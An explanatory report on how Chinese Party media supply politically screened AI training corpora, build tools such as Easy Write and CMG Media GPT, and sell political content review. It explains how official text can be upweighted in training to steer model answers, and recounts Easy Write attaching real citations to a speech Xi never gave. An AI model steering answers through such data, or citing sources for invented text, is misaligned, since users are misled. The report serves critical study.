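# How Chinese Communist Party Media Supply AI Training Data and Build AI Models

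## Who the Party media are and why they want to shape training data

The Chinese Communist Party controls China's main news organisations, and since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 several of them have taken on work that technology companies do elsewhere. They prepare text for training language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), announce models of their own, and sell software that checks writing for political errors. China Media Group (CMG), the national broadcaster, announced a model called CMG Media GPT with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. A laboratory at the People's Daily, the Party's flagship newspaper, compiled a training dataset, and the newspaper's website company offers a writing tool called Easy Write. *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues), a study from the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese journalism and propaganda, reports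 that by mid-2024 eleven major Chinese outlets had opened studios for AI-generated content or joined in building models.

Some of this is ordinary business. Party media also have a political motive, because whoever supplies the text a chatbot is trained on has some influence over its answers.

### Who answers to whom

The CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) created CMG by merging China Central Television, China National Radio and China Radio International into one network under the Central Propaganda Department (officially the Publicity Department in English), the Party body that directs media and ideology. China Daily's *深化党和国家机构改革方案* (2018) lists publicising the Party's theories and policies as CMG's first duty, several places above making good programmes. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that the same reorganisation moved responsibility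 for print, news and film from the government to the department.

The People's Daily is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, the body that formally leads the Party between congresses. Its website company, People's Daily Online, trades on the Shanghai stock exchange under the code 603000 and has ordinary investors. People's Daily Online's *2025年年度股东会决议公告* (2026), a notice of its annual shareholders' meeting, records 1,120 shareholders and proxies taking part, with about 62% of the voting shares. The company therefore has to earn money as well as carry the Party's message, so it has a commercial motive when it advertises an AI product.

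The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), rather than any of these outlets, decides which chatbots may open to the public. The CAC is the internet regulator and also sits directly under the Central Committee. According to Colville and colleagues, a company must "file" its model with the CAC before launch. It hands over its rules for labelling and vetting data, the hostile questions it used in testing, and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. CAC staff then reportedly run their own extensive tests.

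The Party's policy of "public opinion guidance" means steering what people read and think, by promoting content as well as removing it. A regulator can block an AI model's answer, but the Party also needs material to promote, and producing it has always been the job of the Party media.

### Three ways for official text to reach an answer

Take a question such as "Is Taiwan part of China?" A model's reply draws on what its developers fed it at several separate points.

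The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous collection of text (a corpus) and adjusts its internal numbers when it gets the word wrong. Phrases that recur in the corpus become likely in the output. *_China_Chatbot_15*, Colville's 2025 newsletter for the China Media Project, gives the example of the official line that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times". The more heavily a dataset stresses this line, the newsletter explains, the more likely the model is to repeat it as plain fact. At this stage, official text influences the model through sheer quantity. A developer can also run the same process again on a finished model, using a smaller, chosen body of text, which engineers call continued pretraining.

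A model fresh from pretraining continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Instruction fine-tuning teaches it to answer them, using example questions paired with the answers its developers want. *ChatGPT 大模型技术发展与应用* (Xia and Li, 2023), a Chinese review of the technology, describes how OpenAI used this training to curb the uncontrolled output and factual errors of its earlier GPT-3. The examples are few compared with the pretraining corpus, but each one shows the model what a good answer looks like. A developer who takes the example answer on Taiwan from a People's Daily editorial can therefore influence what the model says about Taiwan without adding many copies of the editorial to the training data.

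Retrieval can change a model's answers without changing the model itself. When a user asks a question, software searches a set of documents and gives the model the best matches along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Replacing the documents can change the answers the same day. A model trained almost entirely on foreign text could still give the official line on Taiwan if it could search only a Party archive.

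Keyword filters are separate from training data. They block a question or cut off a reply, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of what the training data contained.

### What "mainstream values" means

Party media promise that their training text conforms with "mainstream values" (主流价值观). In Party usage, the phrase means the positions set by the Party and its media, rather than whatever most people believe, as it would in ordinary English.

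*Mainstream values dimension system and computational model* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) shows this shift in meaning unusually clearly. The researchers, at a state laboratory in the Communication University of China, wanted a computer to score news articles for mainstream values, so they had to define the phrase. They start from the everyday sense, the values that most people accept. They concede that text from the internet may not show what most Chinese people think, since regions and classes differ so much. They then rely on a principle rather than an opinion poll. They reason that because the Party represents the interests of the overwhelming majority, the values it puts forward reflect what that majority believes.

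Their scheme has 21 dimensions, which they drew from the report to the 2022 Party congress, a volume of Xi Jinping's writings and some academic work on Chinese culture. The dimensions include "Party leadership" and "confidence in the path", but many of the others, such as health care, pensions and honesty, are uncontroversial. Nearly two thirds of the roughly 27,000 articles and video entries in the data came from the People's Daily, and all of the video entries came from accounts of Xinhua (the state news agency) and the Communist Youth League.

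Chinese law uses a different term, "core socialist values", for a fixed list of twelve values that the Party adopted in 2012, from prosperity and democracy to patriotism and friendship. Much of the list works as a general moral vocabulary. *CoreValue* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), for instance, builds a labelling scheme on it and applies the scheme to 6,994 sentences about how people behave. "Mainstream values" is a looser term, and its meaning changes with events. The scheme of Wang and colleagues, for example, has separate categories for the pandemic and the Olympics.

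### The case for official corpora

Li Dong is a senior engineer at the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. In *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考* ("Thoughts on Building a Chinese AI Corpus with Chinese Characteristics for the New Era"), Li (2024) argues that the political stance of a model's answers depends mainly on its training corpus. According to Li, ChatGPT and similar foreign models learned from text that was more than 92.6% English and less than 0.1% Chinese. Li warns that because such text carries Western positions, Chinese users who rely on these models may come to doubt their own culture, and ideas the Party rejects, such as "universal values", may enter public debate unnoticed. Li proposes a national corpus of approved Chinese text to prevent this.

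Li takes these percentages from a newspaper article, and they match the word counts that OpenAI released for GPT-3, a model from 2020. Qu (2024), in *大规模精加工通用语料库建设的范例*, a book review in the same journal, gives similar but rounder numbers for GPT-4, over 90% English and under 1% Chinese, but OpenAI has never published a breakdown for that model. English very likely dominates the training data of today's models, but any figure for its share is a guess.

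Li says political standards should be a "hard constraint" on every item in the national corpus. For current affairs, Li recommends Xuexi Qiangguo, the Central Propaganda Department's study app, and People's Data, a database from People's Daily Online. The database's user manual, *人民数据库技术服务手册* (2025), describes a collection that dates from 2004 and combines *People's Daily* content with material from ministries and Party offices. Li wants the corpus to be free and open, and wants developers abroad to adopt it until it becomes the base for Chinese-language training everywhere.

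An early test of ChatGPT gave some evidence for this worry. At the Beijing Institute of Technology, Zhang, Li and Li (2023) tested the chatbot on nine Chinese datasets for *ChatGPT Performance Evaluation on Chinese Language and Risk Measures*. It judged sentiment and summarised news well, but did badly when it had to recall facts without a source text. On one set of such questions it got 16% right, against 24% for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Asked for the first Chinese woman to play in the American women's basketball league, it named Yao Ming, a male player. The researchers concluded that Chinese models should follow national strategy.

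These results support the complaint about thin knowledge of China, but they provide little evidence of political bias. Mistaking Yao Ming for a woman doesn't reflect Western values, and the Chinese side scored only 24%. The political complaint rests on two remarks by the researchers, quoted in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, a New York Times analysis by Pierson and Wang from August 2026. The researchers said that ChatGPT produced a good deal of "biased commentary about China" and that it "would not evade or refuse to answer political questions about China". The second remark is more revealing because it treats a willingness to answer as a problem.

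Li's argument is stronger without ChatGPT's early blunders. Every corpus is a selection that reflects somebody's values, and a model trained mostly on American text will treat some American assumptions as common sense. Even Colville, a persistent critic of Chinese information control, calls the Western tilt of the internet a problematic bias in itself. Singapore's digital minister, whom Colville and colleagues quote, has warned that models trained mainly on English may not suit Singapore or its neighbours. Li, Feng and Huang (2025), in *Breaking through "data bottleneck" of AI large models*, argue for a national corpus platform without appealing to ideology. They say Chinese training text falls short in both quantity and quality.

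Li proposes a national base corpus for checking and correcting the viewpoints of other Chinese corpora, at home and abroad. This is nearly the opposite of offsetting one corpus's bias with corpora biased in other directions, and it only makes sense if the base corpus is itself the standard of what is right. Colville argues that "objectivity" in Chinese law means whatever the Party says is objective. The same newsletter cites a 2024 technical paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes removing "values influenced by regional cultures" from its training data to reduce bias, with American culture as the only example.

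The objection does not change the shortage of good Chinese text or refute the claim that training data carries values, but it shows that this claim does not justify a political test for every document. A corpus meant to represent Chinese thought would need to include Chinese writers who disagree with the Party, and Li's rules would remove those writers first.

### The legal duties that create demand

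Whether or not they accept this argument, developers in China have reason to want approved text because the law holds them responsible for their models' training data and output. The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other departments issued in July 2023. Wang (2026) explains in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the measures require companies to uphold core socialist values and prevent output that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines national unity. Training data must come from lawful sources, and developers must work to improve its accuracy and objectivity. Colville, both alone and with colleagues, interprets this last requirement to mean that the Party decides what counts as accurate.

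The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025. It builds on a technical document from February 2024, which earlier accounts usually cite. Under the standard, a developer must sample each source, such as a website or a data supplier, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source. The developer samples again after collection, with the same limit, and then filters everything that remains. To pass an assessment, the data must be at least 96% clean in a hand-checked sample and at least 98% clean in a larger sample checked by software.

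"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of risk. Many would be familiar anywhere, such as pornography, racial discrimination and breaches of privacy, but the first group, violations of core socialist values, also includes harming the national image. Wang writes that developers must in practice exclude politically sensitive data. The percentage limits still allow a little of it, and Colville suggests this is because varied sources make a better model.

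It is unclear how strictly this is enforced. The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not compulsory, though its stated purposes include supporting the filing of models. Its English translators at Georgetown University doubt that the stricter parts can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), took effect on the same day and has separate rules for pre-training and fine-tuning. The same translators translated a draft of it and note in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* that its idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

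Several provisions of the main standard favour a supplier like the People's Daily, whether or not the drafters intended this. Developers who use foreign data must combine it with domestic data in a reasonable proportion. The standard counts data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as foreign, so Chinese-language text from those places is allowed but doesn't count towards the domestic share. Anyone selling training data must vouch for its origin, quality and safety with supporting documents. The assessment methods in the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard include a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. A developer therefore needs a model that can discuss these subjects at length without straying from the official line, and decades of People's Daily articles provide examples.

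## How official text becomes a training corpus

People's Data, the database that Li recommends for current affairs, holds more than 6 million articles, 700,000 pictures and 4,000 videos, according to People's Daily Online. Its 15 main collections include reports on leaders' activities, Party congress documents, laws, and the contents of five central and 31 provincial Party newspapers. It is built for people who search by keyword and copy what they need from individual articles, but a model developer needs millions of texts in one format, without duplicates or leftover web menus, and some assurance that nothing in them will cause trouble with the regulator.

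### The People's Daily Online corpus

People's Daily Online sells that assurance as a "mainstream values corpus". Two of its managers described the corpus at a media forum, and the People's Daily (2026) printed summaries of their speeches. Yuan Lei, who runs research and development, said the company starts with Party newspaper and website content and important Party and state documents. Staff then sample, gather and label the material and adapt it to particular uses. So far this has produced over 32 million texts, 320,000 question-and-answer pairs and 5 million pictures with matching text.

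The 32 million texts can't all be whole articles from People's Data, which holds about a fifth as many articles. Either the company cuts articles into pieces or most of the text comes from elsewhere, such as its own website.

Tang Weihong, who heads the company's research institute, said that people write both the question and the answer in each pair, choosing subjects on which existing models do badly. Each pair then goes through "three reviews and three proofreads", the routine that Chinese publishers use before printing. This is the clearest case of political screening in the process, since example answers for a chatbot get the same check as an editorial before publication. The corpus also has a "risk control" part, which Tang didn't explain. It probably holds examples of content that a model should avoid or handle carefully.

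According to Tang, more than ten mainstream models already "connect" to the corpus, which helps correct their deviations. "Connect" could mean that developers train their models on the text or only that they let the models search it. Neither manager named the models or gave a launch date, a price or a token count (tokens are the word fragments used to measure training text). Without the names, outsiders cannot check the seller's claim about correcting deviations by testing a model before and after it used the corpus.

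People's Daily Online has a section for large-model corpora on its rights and data page, beside licences for text, pictures and video. Yuan also announced a "corpus community" where organisations can prepare their own datasets and exchange them. The company promised to open part of its basic text there and to provide a free trial of the production tools. Customers can also order custom datasets or have the company review a corpus they already own.

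In June 2026 People's Daily Online added a corpus service for other media organisations, built with members of its Mainstream Values Corpus Ecosystem Alliance. China Telecom's cloud arm supplies computing power. The speech-technology company iFlytek and the academic database CNKI supply tools for cleaning and labelling. Peking University works on standards, and a company with roots at Tsinghua University provides encryption that lets customers process data without exposing it. These are suppliers and partners, so the list doesn't show who trains models on the resulting data. One product that does use the corpus is an office machine for government departments, made with the software group Kingsoft, which drafts and checks official documents.

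On 3 December 2026 People's Daily Online launched the latest addition, "People's Source", a service for retrieval as well as training. It is meant to make official information machine-readable and to get models to rely on it.

### The laboratory behind it

Yuan credited part of the work to the State Key Laboratory of Communication Content Cognition, which is under the People's Daily. The corpus builds on a system the laboratory supplied for testing the safety of models' content. Colville, who profiled the laboratory in late 2024, says its job is to research how AI can strengthen propaganda and censorship, and then help technology companies and state media apply the results. The science ministry oversees about 500 such laboratories and counts this one among its top twenty.

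Colville lists a "clean" dataset for AI developers among the laboratory's products but gives no size, date or customers. The dataset may be an early form of the People's Daily Online corpus or a separate collection. "Clean" usually means free of errors, duplicates and junk, but it can also mean free of politically unacceptable content. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) interprets the legal duty to use "lawful sources" as ruling out anything the authorities censor.

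The laboratory's advertised results deserve some caution. The People's Daily claimed a 90% success rate for AIGC-X, the laboratory's tool for detecting AI-generated content. Colville tested it on a photograph of a path near home and on paragraphs from China Media Project articles, and it labelled both as AI-generated. The tool's small print says it works only on Chinese text, so the English paragraphs were an unfair test, but the error on the photograph is harder to explain.

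### Turning values into numbers

Editors can review 320,000 question-and-answer pairs by hand, but screening 32 million texts requires software that scores each one. The Communication University of China's scheme, with its 21 dimensions of mainstream values, shows how this might work. A state research programme funded the scheme. Wang and colleagues list news gatekeeping and public opinion guidance among its uses, but don't connect it to the People's Daily Online corpus.

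The researchers first tried to find the dimensions automatically. They grouped the keywords of 3,514 articles from a Chinese news site and got recognisable clusters, such as space flight, the Winter Olympics and anti-corruption work. They then tried the tags on videos from a Communist Youth League account, where the results depended on each video's view count. Political videos were few and had vague tags, so they had little effect on the results. The researchers concluded that they still needed experts to draw up the dimensions.

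The experts' 21 dimensions break down into 49 narrower classes, which a computer can tell apart more easily. For each class, the experts supply three to five defining words, and software adds synonyms and related terms. The "traditional culture" class includes filial piety, diligence, loyalty to superiors, chastity and wealth. The "cultural dissemination" class consists largely of terms for the news media's power to guide opinion.

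To score an article, the software picks out up to 20 keywords that set it apart from other articles. It rates each keyword on six attributes: sentiment, field, type of entity, person, place and part of speech. Each of the 49 classes has its own weights for these attributes. For each class, the software multiplies every keyword's ratings by the class's weights and adds up the results. The classes with the highest sums become the article's values.

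For example, the "community of the Chinese nation" class has a sentiment weight of 0.78. In the researchers' sample article, "unity" has a sentiment rating of 0.6 and "people's livelihood" has a rating of 0.3. Based on sentiment alone, "unity" therefore adds about 0.47 to the article's score for that class, and "people's livelihood" about 0.23.

The researchers set out to judge whether an article conforms to the Party's position, but their simple arithmetic sorts articles by subject. An article attacking Party leadership would share many keywords with one praising it, and could score well on the same dimension. The sentiment scale has four levels (neutral, happiness, dedication and patriotism), none of them negative. The researchers also describe a newer version in which a language model, guided by examples from experts, picks out the relevant sentences and explains its choice. This version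 could in principle tell praise from attack, but they give no accuracy figure for either version.

Other Chinese work comes closer to a usable filter. Wang and colleagues describe a 2023 classifier by Cui Dingjie and Xu Bing that grades short texts on five levels according to mainstream values. It reached an F1 score of 0.862, where 1 would mean that it graded every text correctly. A developer could set a minimum grade and discard everything below it. The score measures only how well the classifier reproduces its human labellers' judgements, so the filter's politics depend on who did the labelling. *CVC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead sets out Chinese values as a large collection of rules for training models.

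### Two corpora that anyone can download

Other state bodies give their text away. The Decoder's late 2023 news article *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* describes a dataset of 100 million items, which average 500 tokens each, roughly the length of a short news story. Developers could download it from the CAC's website after registering and verifying their identity. The article credits the dataset to the regulator's committee on AI security governance.

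The Cyber Security Association of China, an industry body, publishes what may be the same series. According to IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，120GB数据量助力大模型训练和AI发展* (2026), it released version 4.0 of its basic corpus of the Chinese internet, at 120 gigabytes, on 15 September 2026. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so that is at most 40 billion characters, or tens of billions of tokens. The two are similar in size, whether or not they are related.

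WanJuan ("ten thousand scrolls") is a dataset from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CMG's partner on CMG Media GPT. Pierson and Wang call it the largest of a handful of Chinese datasets that developers can download free from international sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. It covers history, sport, law, current events, medicine and literature, and its makers designed it to fit "mainstream Chinese values". Versions now exist in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. CMG and People's Daily Online joined the corpus alliance that the laboratory formed in 2023, so they may plausibly have contributed, but their membership doesn't establish how much of their material WanJuan contains.

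WanJuan is likely to have more influence abroad. A developer in Bangkok has little reason to register with China's internet regulator to get a Chinese-language corpus, but could well want free Thai text already formatted for training.

### How much 50 billion tokens can do

Fifty billion tokens is far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet it is a small part of what a modern model reads. The Decoder compared the set with Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta that trained on 2 trillion tokens, of which 50 billion would be 2.5%. Chinese developers have since gone well beyond that. DeepSeek disclosed 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, and Alibaba about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025:

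- 50 billion ÷ 14.8 trillion = 0.34%
- 50 billion ÷ 36 trillion = 0.14%

These calculations concern only size, and neither company has said it used the set. The Decoder judged the set too small to train a capable model on its own, but useful as part of a mixture or for adjusting a model's values.

An overall share of 0.34% can still mean a much larger share of the text on a particular subject. Most of the 14.8 trillion tokens are about things like computer code, recipes and football, which have nothing to do with the status of Taiwan. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is about Taiwan's status, which makes about 1.5 billion. If 2% of the official set is also about it, that adds another billion, and official text makes up 40% of the training data on the question. Both proportions are invented, but official text will be overrepresented in this way on any subject that official sources write a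 great deal about and other people write little about.

Developers can also give the text more weight on purpose. Training on the set four times and on everything else once would raise its share of V3's total from 0.34% to about 1.3%. Developers can also save the set for the end of training, so that less text follows to overwrite what the model learned from it. Its 50 billion tokens would make up a tenth of a final stage of 500 billion.

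Question-and-answer pairs probably have the most influence per word. The People's Daily Online corpus contains 320,000 of them, equal to more than a fifth of the roughly 1.5 million examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3, although they must contain far less text than the corpus's 32 million articles and fragments. A developer would probably not use them all, because a model fine-tuned so heavily on Party positions might get worse at everything else. A few thousand pairs on the most sensitive subjects could be enough to prepare a model for the regulator's test questions.

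### Sending datasets abroad

The Chinese government also wants foreign developers to use Chinese data. In June 2026, the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy, issued a plan to build "high-quality" datasets by the end of 2028. Pierson and Wang report that the plan calls for China to share datasets worldwide, and that China promised data to dozens of developing countries at a Shanghai conference in July.

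The April draft was much vaguer about work abroad. The National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) encouraged dataset builders to take part in "the global data ecosystem" and in international exchanges, but said little else on the subject. Its priority fields were mostly practical, such as farming, energy, weather, health care and self-driving cars, and did not include news or ideology. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026) describes the final plan in similar terms, with six programmes covering supply, labelling, quality, applications, management and commercial value.

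Political text is a tiny part of this effort. The agency counted about 120,000 high-quality datasets by the end of June, totaling 1,565 petabytes, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). That is about 13 million times the size of the 120-gigabyte internet corpus. But the agency promotes Party text through the same channels as industrial data. Tang said the agency had chosen the People's Daily Online corpus as a model case. The first 104 model cases, announced in August 2025, included records for inspecting power stations, according to the Jiangsu government's *Four Projects from Jiangsu Make the List* (2025). The corpus may have come in a later batch.

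Critics worry about the political effects of exporting data. Colville, now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told Pierson and Wang that it gives authoritarian states more power "to dictate a chatbot's values". Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects the combination of free datasets and cheap models to tie developing countries to Chinese technology. Some Chinese advocates openly seek influence. Li says the purpose of a national corpus is to win the initiative in international public opinion and the power to guide it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that state-controlled media already affect chatbots' answers through the chatbots' training data, even without an export plan.

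The usual reply is that existing data leans towards English. That is a strong argument for supplying more text in languages such as Thai and Vietnamese but, as with Li's national corpus, not for a political filter. Leaving out what Beijing dislikes about the South China Sea, where China and Vietnam have rival claims, does not help a Vietnamese developer. The developer can inspect a downloaded dataset and add other sources, which is more than most closed models allow, but will find it much harder to spot what the filter removed, because only the remaining text can be inspected.

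## The models and content-checking services that Party media run

Besides supplying training data, Party media offer finished software under their own names. The main examples are CMG Media GPT, which makes pictures and video; Easy Write, which drafts official documents; and People's Daily Online's review service, which checks other people's work for political mistakes.

### CMG Media GPT

CMG built CMG Media GPT (央视听媒体大模型) with the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2023. Its Chinese name describes it as a model for audiovisual media, and its best-documented use is drawing cartoons. According to Jiang's *State TV airs China’s first AI-developed cartoon series, Qianqiu Shisong*, CMG supplied its huge archive of video and audio, and the laboratory supplied the AI technology. The training material also included classical Chinese poetry, according to Cartoon Brew, an animation news site.

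CMG began showing *Qianqiu Shisong* in February 2024. Its 26 episodes, each about seven minutes long, retell famous poems and the stories behind them. The training taught the model to imitate ink-wash painting and to draw buildings and people that look right for ancient China. Wang Yanfeng, a researcher at the laboratory, said at the launch that the project had started only six months earlier.

It is harder to tell how much of the cartoon this one model made. The laboratory said that generative AI was used at every stage, from art design to post-production, but CMG Media GPT was only one of the systems involved. TechNode credits both the model and the laboratory's own technology. The laboratory described the model itself more modestly, as "a low-cost and efficient concept-design tool for character and scene designs". It also said the model could greatly reduce the time and cost of animation,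 which is plausible, but the reports of the launch give no figures.

The cartoon is political, at least by the Party's definition. Wang and colleagues count traditional culture among the mainstream values, and attractive programmes are part of public opinion guidance. Shen Haixiong, who runs CMG, is also a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department. But making patriotic programmes with new software is still ordinary work for a broadcaster, and the poems were a natural first choice for a model that was good at ink-wash landscapes.

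CMG has since changed partners, or at least added many. On 26 August 2026 it began a joint project to build a "央视听大模型", the 2023 name without the word for "media". Shangguan News (2026) reported the launch in *协同共建！全力推动总台数智化转型系统性变革座谈会在京召开* but did not explain whether the model is a new version of the old one or a replacement. Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, promised to take a large part in the project. Alibaba Cloud offered Chinese-made chips, AI models and tools for preparing training data to help CMG "perfect" its own model for mainstream media, a word that suggests CMG already had something to improve.

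Shen made the clearest statement about values in his speech at the meeting. He called CMG an important stronghold of the Party's ideology and said it must therefore stay at the front of new technology. He also promised a system for governing the safety of AI in the media. Volcano Engine's vice-president, Wei Jiaxu, said that a supplier to mainstream media must put values first and can't simply sell computing power. Neither man described a rule that the model follows or a test that it has to pass.

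CMG's other AI launches in 2026 were also mostly about production. In October it opened a platform for making short dramas and animated comics in several languages. The first project is a comic in which CMG's virtual presenter Liya travels through different civilisations (CCTV News, 2026, *声光和鸣！国际视听艺术之夜在上海举办*). An Xiaoyu, who took part in the launch, runs CMG's Asian and African language programmes and edits its international channel, CGTN, so foreign viewers are probably a large part of the intended audience.

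In August, CMG launched a platform for sharing expert knowledge about AI, which is the nearest thing to an information service. The Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union's notice *CMG Launches Global AI Wisdom Platform* (2026) lists emergency response and the assessment of overseas business risks among the platform's uses, but doesn't connect it with CMG Media GPT.

The record shows a tool for making programmes, not one that steers a public chatbot. CMG could still influence chatbots through ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which all sent executives to the August meeting and run popular chatbots. Shen listed exclusive, high-quality training data among the things CMG brings to its partners. If CMG let those companies train their public models on its archive, that would matter far more than producing a cartoon. The published commitments, however, are for the companies to supply technology to CMG.

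### Easy Write

Easy Write (写易) appeared in early 2024, around the annual meeting of China's legislature. The *People's Daily*, whose laboratory helped develop it, calls it a "mainstream values LLM" (large language model) and offers it to Party organisations, state companies and official media. Alex Colville tried it for the China Media Project later that year and found that users could have it draw on the *People's Daily* archive, on Xi Jinping's "important speeches", or on both. One request suggested in the search bar was to summarise a Party branch's work.

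The restriction applies to the sources that Easy Write consults, and it can't cover everything the underlying model was trained on. Even the 6 million articles in People's Data, at a generous 1,000 tokens each, would total only 6 billion tokens, or 0.04% of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. A model trained on so little would struggle to write a decent paragraph. Easy Write almost certainly uses a model trained on a much larger and more varied collection of text, then supplies it with approved documents to work from.

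That would make Easy Write a retrieval system, with the user choosing which documents it searches. It also lists the articles and speeches it has cited. The laboratory may have fine-tuned the model too, but neither feature requires fine-tuning. The internet regulator's model, by contrast, is supposed to have Xi Jinping's thought built in through training.

Retrieval has two advantages for a government office. The tool can use a new Party slogan on the day the newspaper prints it, and an official can look up a cited speech to check the wording, which is impossible when a model repeats something from its training. But the model still has its general knowledge, and when the search finds nothing suitable, it can answer from that knowledge or make poor use of an unsuitable document.

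In Colville's tests, Easy Write produced a suitable work report for a Party official in Sichuan on "new quality productivity", Xi's term for growth driven by advanced technology. The report included statistics from the *People's Daily* and real development projects. The tool also gave a good explanation of the "Two Creates", a slogan about renewing traditional culture, but it found only some of the history of several other slogans. Colville thought it could be a useful research tool for anyone studying Party language.

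Then he asked for a speech called "My Favourite Cat" in the style of Xi Jinping. It started with cats, turned abruptly to pandas, and later returned to cats with some references to literature about them. The Chinese word for panda (熊猫) contains the character for cat (猫), and Xi has often mentioned pandas. Colville suspects that the software matched the character and pulled out the panda speeches. If so, the model did roughly what its designers wanted by keeping to something Xi had said, even though he was talking about pandas.

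When asked for Xi's thoughts on beating the morning rush hour, Easy Write produced a text with no citations and labelled it an ordinary article. Presumably no speech was close enough to retrieve, so the model wrote from general knowledge, and the label at least warned the user. The cat speech is more worrying because the tool attached real sources to something Xi never said. Colville notes that *People's Daily* staff have lost their careers over careless mistakes in Party wording.

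Easy Write also has a proofreader that checks for spelling mistakes, bad grammar and politically sensitive terms. Researchers at the newspaper said it had been used on coverage of the 2024 legislative meeting and called it a "powerful tool". Colville tested it on the National Day speech by Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te. It flagged references to the war in Ukraine and to Han Kuo-yu, a Taiwanese opposition politician. Chinese state media had furiously condemned Lai's statements that Taiwan and China are not subordinate to each other and that Beijing cannot represent Taiwan, but the proofreader did not flag them.

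The program seems to recognise risky names and subjects but not risky claims. Each word in "not subordinate to each other" is harmless, but the sentence offends through its meaning. Wang and colleagues' scoring method has a similar weakness.

The test was a little unfair, because nobody at the *People's Daily* would submit Lai's speech for proofreading. A loyal writer is more likely to make slips, such as using an outdated title or carelessly choosing a name, and a list of terms may catch many of these. The failure would matter more if someone used the same software to filter text from the open internet, where many writers deliberately express views like Lai's.

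One researcher's test with a few prompts can't establish an error rate. Language models have also improved enormously since 2024, and a newer one would probably handle the cat speech better. But even with a newer model, an official who takes a phrase from an authoritative five-year-old editorial may get the current line wrong, because the Party's position changes while old articles stay in the archive.

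At the time, no other official outlet had covered Easy Write, and the *People's Daily* had barely advertised it. Colville suggests that the tool's faults may explain the lack of publicity, and that its developers may have built it partly to show support for the government's AI policy. Another possible explanation is that a tool for writing Party branch reports doesn't need much publicity.

The tool, or a successor, still seems to be available. In December 2026 the AI menu on People's Daily Online listed "Intelligent Writing" (智能写作), at a web address beginning with "xy", the initials of Easy Write's Chinese name, *xieyi*. The company also moved further into office work in July 2026, when it introduced an "AI digital employee" with the staff number 001. It presented this as a shift from owning AI technology to making good use of it.

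The company also wants to apply the idea behind Easy Write much more widely. People's Source, its new service for supplying official information to AI models, launched with a partner programme. The title of People's Daily Online's launch speech, *把权威信源，注入每一次“AI的回答”* (2026), means "putting authoritative sources into every 'AI answer'". Easy Write's users know they have chosen the *People's Daily* as their source, but someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about Taiwan may not notice where its search results came from unless the chatbot displays them.

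### Selling political review

The content-checking business is older than either model, and it exists because the Chinese state leaves so much censorship to companies. Batke and Edelson, in *II. Service-Level Censorship*, point out that most of what people in China write online never reaches the "Great Firewall", the barrier between the Chinese internet and the rest of the world. Private companies such as the owners of WeChat and Weibo monitor and censor it. These companies, like any business with a website, need people who can recognise a political problem.

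The mistakes can be as small as a map that misrepresents Beijing's claims in the South China Sea or a picture that happens to include a disgraced official, according to Cai and Zhuang in *Why Chinese entities are turning to People’s Daily censorship AI*. The regulator can impose heavy fines or suspend part of a business without warning. Nationalist users may organise a boycott, and competitors sometimes look for errors to report. Companies, public institutes and even individuals therefore pay to have their material checked before publishing it.

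In a March 2021 advertisement, People's Daily Online said it had been in the content-checking business for nine years and had nearly 1,000 staff at four review centres. It set up a platform for outside customers in 2018, and a year later it introduced the idea of a "risk-control brain", an AI system for finding and predicting problems. It offered round-the-clock checks of text, pictures, video, audio, games and social media.

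Customers could choose between two main arrangements:

- **Human review.** Staff look for political content, terrorism, pornography, gambling and drugs. They can also check advertisements and page layouts, build a customer's list of banned keywords, and assess its own reviewers. The company advertised this as the deeper, more customised service.
- **Software with human support.** The software patrols a customer's site for violations, while specialists interpret the results and write reports. The company advertised this as the standard, cheaper service.

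The software service includes a "risk-control calendar". Some posts are harmless for most of the year but dangerous around a political anniversary, so the company warns customers beforehand and searches their sites for related material. A fixed list of keywords would miss these posts because the risk depends on the date.

People's Daily Online also trains reviewers from other companies. Its teachers include government officials and specialists in public opinion, and students who pass an exam receive a certificate. The course advertisement opens with six questions, such as whether readers can judge the exact limits of every content law and whether they can recheck all their old material when the rules change. Few managers could honestly answer "yes" to all six, but according to the advertisement, a single "no" means that "content risk" may be on its way.

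The company calls content risk control one of its four main lines of business, but the advertisement names no customers and gives no prices or revenue. A staff of nearly 1,000 suggests a substantial operation and shows that much of the work still needed people in 2021, even with the "brain".

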